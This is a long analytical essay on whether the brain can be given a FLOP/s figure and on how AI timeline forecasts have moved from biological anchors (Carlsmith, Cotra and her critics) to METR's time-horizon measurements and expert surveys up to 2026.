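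In 1988, Hilary Putnam showed how to describe an ordinary object as running a program. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a wall's molecules are arranged differently at each of four successive moments. If we label the first and third arrangements A and the second and fourth B, the wall has run the program under that description. If such a labelling is enough for computing, then whether the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or any other number depends only on how we describe it.

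Chalmers replied in the 1990s that one matching sequence is not enough. A physical system carries out a computation only if its causes and effects match the program's rules for every state and input, including those that never occur. For example, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers must give the right sum for all 65,536 possible pairs, under labels fixed in advance. The wall does not compute, because its labels were chosen after the event and don't show what it would have done with a different input.

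The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015) added a condition about purpose. It holds that a mechanism computes if it has the function of transforming its states according to a rule that does not depend on what the states are made of. Brains plausibly have such a function, since evolution shaped them to turn signals into behaviour, while walls do not. But Piccinini and Sonya Bahar have also argued that neurons compute in their own way, neither digital nor analog, which echoes von Neumann's doubts about the brain's code.

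Searle anticipated stricter definitions and thought they missed the deeper point, which is that someone must still interpret the states as symbols. Even if he is right, this matters little for forecasts, because he accepted in the same paper that computers can simulate the brain's operations. A machine's FLOP/s rating also depends on a convention about which voltages stand for which numbers, but that convention is public and fixed, so anyone can check the rating.

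Chalmers's condition keeps the claim that a physical system computes from being trivial by requiring correct behaviour over the full range of inputs. Max H requires much the same of a FLOP/s figure. A brain may well meet this requirement for some computation of its own, but there is no evidence that it does so for 10¹⁵ floating-point additions and multiplications per second.

### Carlsmith's reply and his four meanings

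Carlsmith had largely avoided these objections in 2020 by estimating how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks. His estimates assume that some number of FLOP/s would be enough, but not that the brain itself does anything like a FLOP, so they can hold even if the brain lacks a clock, works in parallel and behaves randomly.

The answer to his question about how many bricks would replace a steel bridge depends on what the bridge must do. It might be 100,000 for a bridge that carries cars and 150,000 for one that must also carry lorries. Both answers can be correct because they describe brick bridges that meet different requirements, not a property of the steel.

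People who speak of the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain could, Carlsmith suggests, mean any of four things.

| Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks, by any method | Studying one working example does not reveal the minimum |
| The FLOP/s needed to do them in a brain-like way | Someone has to say how brain-like |
| The FLOP/s needed by a system that people could actually find | The answer depends on how they search |
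| Some other analogy with manufactured computers | It turns into one of the first two, or needs its own explanation |

Moravec and Kurzweil did not say clearly which meaning they had in mind. Carlsmith finds some support for reading them as asking how much computation the tasks need by any method, which is the meaning a forecast of capability should use. Requiring the computation to be brain-like allows too many answers, because a simulation could copy the brain's spikes or its individual molecules and count as brain-like either way. Whether engineers could find the method matters a great deal in practice, but including that condition makes the number depend on engineers as well as on brains. Max H attacks the analogy with manufactured computers, since it treats the brain as a product with a performance rating.

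Carlsmith's own question, how much would be enough, needs no unique answer.

### What the objections do to each kind of claim

| Objection | Equivalence claim | Sufficiency claim | Necessity claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s rates whole machines | Defeated | Left open | A synapse count cannot support it |
| The brain is not a computer | Defeated, if the brain is supposed to run arithmetic steps | Left open, unless some behaviour is not computable | A synapse count cannot support it |
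| Computing depends on the observer | No single figure is correct | Left open | Left open, but counting the brain's operations is no evidence for it |

Max H's example of a gas shows why the sufficiency claim still holds. A computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can simulate the gas particles even though they perform no FLOP. If the same computer can simulate a brain in enough detail to reproduce the brain's outputs, it has enough FLOP/s for the brain's tasks, whether or not synapses perform FLOP.

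The same example undermines the necessity claim. Someone who wants to know only the pressure of the gas does not need to follow its particles. The pressure of a simple gas is *nRT/V*, where *n* is the amount of gas, *T* its temperature, *V* its volume and *R* a constant. Calculating it takes two multiplications and a division, or three FLOP. A proof that the particle simulation could not be done with fewer FLOP would not change this.

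Arithmetic done by hand is a more extreme case. Simulating a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the two minutes a person needs for one long multiplication takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A pocket calculator gets the answer with one multiplication, so the simulation uses 17 orders of magnitude more computation than the task requires. The gap is surely smaller for tasks that suit the brain, such as recognising a face, but nobody knows how much smaller.

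People who doubt that AI will advance quickly can't rely on a synapse count either. Even if Dettmers's figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s had been sound, it would have shown only how much computation one kind of imitation of the brain takes, and machines might do the same work with less. Cannell's conclusion about superintelligence has a similar weakness, because a brain that uses each synaptic operation efficiently might still use far more operations than its tasks require. He treated that as a separate question about software.

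Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and uses most of the brain's resources. If so, the compute needed to imitate the brain would be close to the minimum needed for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate this suggestion. Testing it would require evidence about what other methods can achieve, which synapse counts don't provide.

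### What a sufficiency claim still has to assume

A sufficiency claim avoids the category error by making a falsifiable prediction about computers. It assumes that the brain's part in each task is computable, which Penrose denies on grounds that have not held up. It also assumes that the simulation includes everything in the brain that affects the outputs. If slow chemical changes between spikes turn out to affect what people can do, a figure based on spikes alone will be too low, but this would be a measurement error rather than a category error.

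Cobb's point about the body matters in practice for tasks that need hands or eyes, because Carlsmith counts only the brain's share of such tasks. A computer that matched a carpenter's brain could not build a table without a suitable body, and the brain's methods may depend on the details of that body. A body matters much less for tasks such as writing software, where the inputs and outputs are text.

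Memory speed matters too, because brains store long-term memories in the same places that process signals, whereas most computers move numbers between separate memory and processors. If a brain-like program used each weight only once, running it at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 300 H100s instead of one.

The largest assumption is about software, since a suitable program could exist without anyone knowing how to write it. Developers now train networks that need not resemble the brain, so forecasting a date requires estimating how much computation training will take.

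## 2020 to 2026: forecasts based on the computation needed for training

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, made the first detailed public estimate of the computation needed to train a "transformative" AI model. She then estimated when developers could afford it. Her median date, 2052, now looks too late to many forecasters, including Cotra. Most of the error came from an input unrelated to the brain.

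### From running a mind to training one

Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a computer as powerful as the brain would be cheap. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said that such forecasts expected machine intelligence too soon because they underestimated the computation needed to find the right program. For a neural network, that search is training, and it takes far more computation than running the trained network. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and uses about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a trillion times as much.

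Cotra defined "transformative" AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25. She pictured one trained model, with many copies at work across the economy. It would not have to match people at everything. She forecast when developers could afford to train such a model, and used that date as a stand-in for its arrival. Several specialised systems might transform the economy sooner, and a shortage of training data might delay the change.

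### The six anchors

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses to estimate how much training compute advanced AI needs. Cotra used six. Three of them, the neural network anchors, start from Carlsmith's central estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. She lowered this tenfold because a transformative model could be less capable than a person, then raised it a hundredfold because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. A camera, for instance, takes more resources to make than an eye and records less detail. These adjustments give a model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At the ratio of weights to computation typical of networks in 2020, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

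She then estimated the training compute from the model's size:

training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8

*F* is the model's FLOP/s and *P* is its number of weights. *K* × *P*^0.8 is the number of data points needed to train it, which she estimated from data on existing networks. *H* is the effective horizon, the number of seconds the model must run before its trainers can tell whether it did well. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while a model that works on a mathematics problem for an hour gets one data point for that hour.

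One of her examples is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 10¹¹ FLOP/s and 3 × 10⁹ weights. With *K* at 1,700, it needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, her figure for 2020, this would have cost about $200 million.

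Cotra called the right horizon for a transformative model her biggest source of uncertainty. Short tasks might be enough, since a model that has learned to predict text may pick up longer skills with little further training. But people can master a new subject over months, and evolution probably developed that ability by selecting among animals over whole lifetimes. If a model had to acquire this ability the same way, each data point could take years of simulated experience. She therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

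| Anchor | Derivation | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴, then raised a thousandfold | 10²⁷ (10²⁸ after a further correction) | 5% |
| Short horizon | Model of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, horizon around 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Same FLOP/s, 7.5 × 10⁸ weights, horizon around 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Model of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, horizon around 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
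| Long horizon | Model of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, horizon around 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

She calculated her medians by combining ranges of values, so they do not exactly match the formula's results for single values. All the medians assume the algorithms of 2020.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs between birth and about age 32. Cotra raised it a thousandfold, mainly because networks learn much more slowly than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She also ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, which was roughly AlphaStar's training compute, and discounted values up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that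 if so little compute were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model or at least made a great deal of money trying. This correction raised the anchor's median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

The genome anchor treats each of the 750 million bytes in the human genome as one weight. Evolution searched among compact genomes that specify large brains, and AI researchers might find a similarly compact design. Cotra doubted that they would soon, because such a network would use each weight millions of times more intensively than existing networks do. The mouse genome is also about the same size, so by the same reasoning a model that quickly learns new video games should have cost only a few million dollars to train, but no one had trained one.

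For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago. She assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. She thought developers could probably use much less computation than this. Natural populations are far larger than an efficient search needs, and AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than evolution did in a second.

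Cotra chose the weights using her own judgement, and she told Filan that nearly all the criticism she received was about them. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, the economist David Roodman objected to a draft's "ecumenical" approach of giving some credence to every anchor. An average of incompatible theories can look more informed than it is. But Cotra found that weighting the anchors equally gave a similar median, though a different chance of transformative AI in the next five or ten years.

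Cotra extended the claim that a certain amount of computation is enough to cover training as well, so the category-error objection does not defeat her forecast. She used the brain figure only to guess how large a network must be, and assumed that a network of that size, trained in the usual way, would be capable enough. Developers might still train such a network and find that it lacks the necessary abilities.

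### From training compute to a date

In 2020 the medium-horizon anchor would have cost 3 × 10³⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷, or 3 × 10¹⁷ dollars, which is thousands of times the world's annual output. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

1. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years.
2. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, until it reached 1% of the output of the largest national economy.
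3. Better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result, by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

Multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute, the amount of computation that would have achieved the same result with the older algorithms. By 2045, on these assumptions, ten halvings in price would let a dollar buy about 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending would have reached its limit, roughly $440 billion if US output grew by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020. Algorithms would have improved about 700-fold:

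10²⁰ × 4.4 × 10¹¹ × 700 ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

Developers could therefore afford the training computation estimated by the medium-horizon anchor in about 2045. Combining all the anchors, Cotra put the probability that a transformative model would be affordable at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even the evolution anchor's estimate proved too low.

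Cotra's spending assumption looked bold at the time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares it with 2022 tournament forecasts by superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so spending had already passed the superforecasters' figure and was rising towards Cotra's.

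### Must machines use computation as biology does?

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the method itself. He argued that machines will not use computation as brains or evolution do, so the amount biology used is no guide to how much they will need. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that machines will match it once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Evolution improved brains through random mutation and selection, whereas gradient descent calculates a useful change to every weight at once. A later method might be as far ahead of gradient descent as gradient descent is ahead of evolution, and Yudkowsky expected researchers to find one before current methods would succeed in the 2050s.

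Yudkowsky also distrusted Cotra's date. According to a joke known as Platt's law, people always predict human-level AI about thirty years ahead, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. In *Bio Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander retells the dispute as an imaginary dialogue. Yudkowsky predicts that someone will publish another thirty-year estimate two years before the end of the world, and Open Philanthropy replies that its method would also have pointed to around 2050 if someone had used it in earlier years. If so, the method does not always give an answer of thirty years. But anyone who reconstructs an earlier forecast already knows how computing has progressed since, which makes the reply less convincing.

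Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had called Cotra's forecast the most informative one he knew in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He replied to Yudkowsky in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Cotra had not assumed developers would build transformative AI in the ways her anchors describe. He presented her method as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. If training a very large network by existing methods would work, he argued, a better method could only bring the date forward. On this view, Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to expect transformative AI earlier than Cotra did.

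Karnofsky's reply is sound, since Cotra claimed only that the computation would be sufficient, but his upper limit rests on a guess. Nobody has shown that 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a transformative model, and Cotra allowed a 10% chance that none of her anchors would be enough. Yudkowsky is right that biology cannot supply a lower limit. The long-horizon and evolution anchors don't show that AI must be decades away, because less computation than they estimate might be enough.

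Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is a nearly optimal learning machine. He replied to Yudkowsky that engineers do not search for intelligence independently of evolution, since deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain. His rival model gives the most weight to the computation in a single human lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP, rather than extrapolating from a brain-sized network to 10³⁴ FLOP or more. Companies could already afford 10²⁴ FLOP, so the remaining task was to improve the learning algorithms, and he expected human-level AI within about a decade.

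Cotra and Cannell disagree mainly about whether machines can learn from as little experience as people do. Cotra noted that no existing network came close, while Cannell cited the brain as evidence that a physical system can do it. Engineers could still take a long time to find a comparable algorithm, however, and a forecast based on the lifetime anchor has to assume that they will find it quickly.

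### How the forecast moved

Cotra revised her own forecast within two years. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She now thought a model would be transformative if it could do most AI research, because it could then speed up the development of more capable models. Such a model might not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. Much of its work would be programming, where a test shows within seconds or minutes whether a change has worked, so a short horizon seemed more plausible than before. The faster progress of recent AI systems also influenced her, but a new estimate of the brain's FLOP/s was not among her main reasons.

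Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model in 2023. In his version, AI systems that can do only part of the work of research still speed up progress in chips and algorithms, so the next systems arrive sooner. This moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander's retrospective on the forecast.

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against data from Epoch AI. Alexander also applies the results to Cotra's model, since Davidson and Cotra used similar growth rates.

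| | Growth assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Growth measured by Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | About 2.8 times a year | 3.6 times a year |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3 times a year | 3.0 times a year |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |

The figure of 2.8 is calculated from the two below it, and 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. The forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation, but they did not account for companies training their largest models for longer. Algorithms account for most of the discrepancy. Over five years, growth of 10.7 times a year produces more than 200 times as much effective compute as growth of 3.6 times a year.

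Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They found that training a classifier to the same accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise a task that no model can yet do. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Alexander cites later research showing that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching a classifier from 2012 had become an easy task, so it was a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

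Crox found that Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043 when it uses Epoch's growth rates. A simpler calculation gives much the same result. GPT-3's training compute was 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is eleven orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, it reaches the anchor in about 20 years, in 2040, whereas growth by a factor of 10.7 a year takes less than 11 years and reaches it around 2031.

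Alexander concludes that Cotra's date was too late more because she underestimated growth in effective compute than because of her anchors. He notes that removing every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change her forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Soon after the report appeared, the blogger Nostalgebraist made the related criticism that its conclusion came mostly from assuming that computation would keep getting cheaper, since even an absurdly large requirement becomes affordable if the trend lasts long enough. He mentioned the algorithm forecast only as a further weak point, but it turned out to matter more. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought she was overconfident because she gave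 growth rates single values instead of ranges.

Alexander has strong evidence for the growth rates, which Epoch measured, but weaker evidence for the date, because transformative AI has not arrived. He compares the corrected forecast with what forecasters now expect, and they could be wrong too. Gains from algorithms are also harder to measure than the number of chips in a training run. If the threefold figure reflects tasks that researchers have learned to optimise, progress towards a model that can transform the economy may be slower, as Cotra originally worried.

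Yudkowsky's prediction has had mixed results. Alexander finds that no new method has made effective compute useless as a measure, although since 2024 developers have also improved results by letting models compute for longer before answering. If present expectations hold, Yudkowsky was still right that the 2050s were too late. He had argued that the date would be earlier whether deep learning succeeded quickly or something else replaced it.

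### Training runs pass the lifetime anchor

The first of Cotra's anchors to face a test was the lowest. Google's language model PaLM, which the company described in April 2022, has 540 billion weights and trained on 780 billion tokens. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token:

6 × 5.4 × 10¹¹ × 7.8 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training PaLM took more than twice the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime. The model could explain jokes and solve some school mathematics problems, but it could not do most people's jobs, and economic growth did not speed up.

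Cotra had not expected 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough, so her adjusted medians of 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ are a fairer test. They assume the algorithms of 2020, so a later training run that uses better algorithms is equivalent to a larger run in 2020. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithms had improved threefold a year for four years, that run was equivalent to one with 81 times as much computation in 2020, or about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Outside estimates put the largest training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be equivalent to about 10²⁹ at the same rate of improvement.

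Effective compute has therefore probably passed both versions of the lifetime anchor. Models trained since PaLM are far more useful, especially for programming, but the world economy is not growing anywhere near ten times faster. This counts against the lifetime anchor as an estimate of how much computation existing training methods need. It barely affects Cotra's forecast, because she gave that anchor a weight of only 5%. Cannell can answer that these networks still learn from far more text than any person reads, so no one has yet tried a lifetime's computation with an algorithm as good as the brain's.

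The next anchor, the short-horizon one, is 10³¹ FLOP. Effective compute was 10²⁹ FLOP in 2025 and would reach this anchor around 2027 if it kept growing by a factor of 10.7 a year. This is a harder test than the previous anchor because Cotra gave it four times as much weight.

### How far an error in the brain figure moves the date

Cotra told Filan that the brain's FLOP/s was the most important input to get right, since it affects all six anchors. Its effect on the date depends on how fast effective compute grows. If the requirement is too low by some factor, the delay in years is

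delay = log(factor) ÷ log(yearly growth)

A tenfold error shifts the forecast date by 1 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6, or 1.8 years, at the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra assumed. At the 10.7-fold growth Epoch measured, the shift is 1 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7, or about 1 year. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ and Dettmers's 10²¹ differ by six orders of magnitude, which shifts the date by about 11 years at Cotra's rate or 6 years at Epoch's.

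These delays apply when training compute rises in proportion to the brain figure, as it does for the lifetime and genome anchors. For the neural network anchors, a larger model also needs more data because it has more weights. Cotra estimated that a tenfold increase in the model's FLOP/s raises its training compute about a hundredfold, which doubles the delay.

| Error in the brain figure | Anchor | Delay at 3.6 times a year | Delay at 10.7 times a year |
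|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Lifetime or genome | 1.8 years | 1 year |
| Tenfold | Neural network | 3.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 10¹⁵ instead of 10²¹ | Lifetime or genome | 11 years | 6 years |
| 10¹⁵ instead of 10²¹ | Neural network | 22 years | 12 years |

A tenfold error in the brain figure therefore matters little, though a millionfold error would still change most plans. As with the older hardware forecasts, this depends on continued growth in compute. In Cotra's model, spending reaches its limit of 1% of output in the early 2040s and then grows only as fast as the economy. Effective compute then grows about 1.8 times a year, so a tenfold error shifts the forecast by four years instead of 1.8, or by eight years for the neural network anchors.

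Growth may slow well before then. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger expansions of computing capacity take longer to complete. Companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by devoting a larger share of their chips to training, but after that the growth would have to slow. Researchers would also have fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so growth in both parts of effective compute could slow together. A high estimate for the brain would then delay the forecast date by more than the table suggests, because the date would fall in the years of slow growth. The feedback Davidson describes could instead speed up growth if AI systems accelerate research enough.

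The arithmetic also assumes that computation is the only obstacle. Filan pointed out that a computer performing 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take more than 300 years to complete 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra answered that developers can process many data points at once, for example by dividing 100 million of them into 1,000 steps of 100,000 each. This works well for short tasks but helps less if each data point is a year of experience that the model must process in order, although the model could run much faster than a person. A shortage of suitable data would also delay the date, and growth rates for computation don't account for that delay. The same would be true if people's abilities depended on a non-computable process of the kind Penrose proposed.

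Even a perfect measurement of the brain would leave the horizon uncertain. The medians for the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by seven orders of magnitude, which is about 13 years of growth at 3.6 times a year, or 7 years at 10.7 times a year. Which anchor is closer to the truth depends on how well the skills a model learns on short tasks carry over to long ones, and developers learn this by training and testing models. The AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), therefore bases its estimate of the effective compute required on the research organisation METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI systems can complete, rather than on the brain.

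## 2022 to 2026: forecasts from measured performance, and objections from consciousness

Forecasters who start from measured performance give AI systems tasks, record which ones the systems finish, and extend the trend, rather than estimating how much computation the brain performs. The most widely used measurements come from METR.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software. A three-second task is to pick out the one file in a list of four that contains a certain kind of program. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input to a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program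 for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. The method has four steps:

1. Software engineers and other specialists attempt the tasks against the clock. The average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) becomes the task's length. Where METR has no usable human times, researchers estimate the length.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the results.
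3. METR fits a curve to each model's results: p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))). Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* the task's length, *h* the model's horizon and β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.
4. METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line.

By this method, the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025), doubling every 207 days. Extending this trend put the horizon at one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

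No step in the method uses an estimate of the brain's computation. It uses people only to measure how long tasks take, so the result would be the same if their brains performed 10¹³ FLOP/s or 10²¹. Like the older forecasts, it has the advantage that exponential growth limits how far an error moves the forecast date. If every horizon were ten times too long, correcting the error would delay the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at the original rate.

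### The figures at the end of 2026

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. According to METR (2026), the change alone cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. More recent accounts, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), put it at about four months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026:

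| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, but at a higher success rate. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed, though the intervals are wide enough that this could be chance.

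A forecast depends heavily on which column it starts from. Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month takes 3.8 doublings, or 15 months at four months each, which gives a date around May 2027. Starting from 70 minutes takes 7.2 doublings, which gives mid-2028. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend in this way to a working week, month and year. It warns that the dates are extrapolations and that their error bands leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

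The chart also has too few long tasks to measure long horizons reliably. METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable, and the last model it added, Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, was already at that limit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that carries the chart, says the organisation lacks the capacity to test every release.

Two independent reanalyses support the trend more than they support the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including those for tasks that no human tester completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that would move a forecast by about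 five months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, a possible bias that remains untested.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether multiplying a task's length by a given factor always makes it harder for AI systems by the same amount. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that a doubling of the time horizon is not a fixed amount of progress. Nobody has measured how much harder a month-long task is than a day-long one.

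On 20 November METR published a new round of tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast progress on skills relevant to AI research and say these skills are becoming harder to measure. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America's summary is that progress remains exponential on tasks a program can check, while judgement lags behind.

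Other evidence from the same month conflicts on whether the extrapolation is too slow or too fast. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of its own AI systems. If the acceleration continues, a straight line on METR's chart will underestimate progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

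The public can't check most of this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. It added that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI systems do in real jobs, using data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. Such a gap is plausible because automatically scored tasks are tidier than ordinary work. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than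 on tidier ones of the same length, but that performance on both improved at similar rates. Naam's comparison covers only a few months at one company, so it is a reason to widen the range of forecast dates rather than to replace the trend.

### Two routes from measurements to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems outperform the best human programmers in early 2027. Its authors' median dates were somewhat later. The group's AI Futures Model starts from growth in effective compute and METR's record of how horizons have lengthened as compute grew. The forecaster chooses the horizon at which AI systems could take over all the programming at an AI company, and the model gives a date for reaching it. In the model, AI systems speed up research after that date, and the forecaster must estimate how quickly they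 become good at choosing experiments. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

The required horizon sets the target that the trend must reach, as the brain figure did in older forecasts. Like that figure, it is a judgement, since nobody knows whether a company could hand over its programming at a horizon of a month or of several years. Lengthening the horizon from a month to a year takes 3.6 doublings, or a little over a year at the current rate. Forecasters can check a horizon requirement as they go by seeing what companies hand over to models with known horizons, but they have no comparable way to check whether 10¹⁵ FLOP/s matches a brain.

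The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveyed its expert panel in April and May, and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of superforecasters. The survey's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This demanding standard partly explains why its forecasts differ from those of the AI Futures Project, whose milestone covers only programming. The Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

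Some panellists may have an estimate of the brain's computing power in mind when they answer, but the survey has no question about it. The survey would still produce a median if every panellist rejected the idea of a FLOP/s figure for the brain.

### Where brain figures remain

Brain figures survive mainly in models that have to state an amount of computation rather than a date. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, uses one to price the work of machines. Epoch ranks all tasks from the easiest to the hardest and gives each a position *i* between 0 and 1. The least computation that can replace one worker for a year is then

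10^(15 + 9i) FLOP

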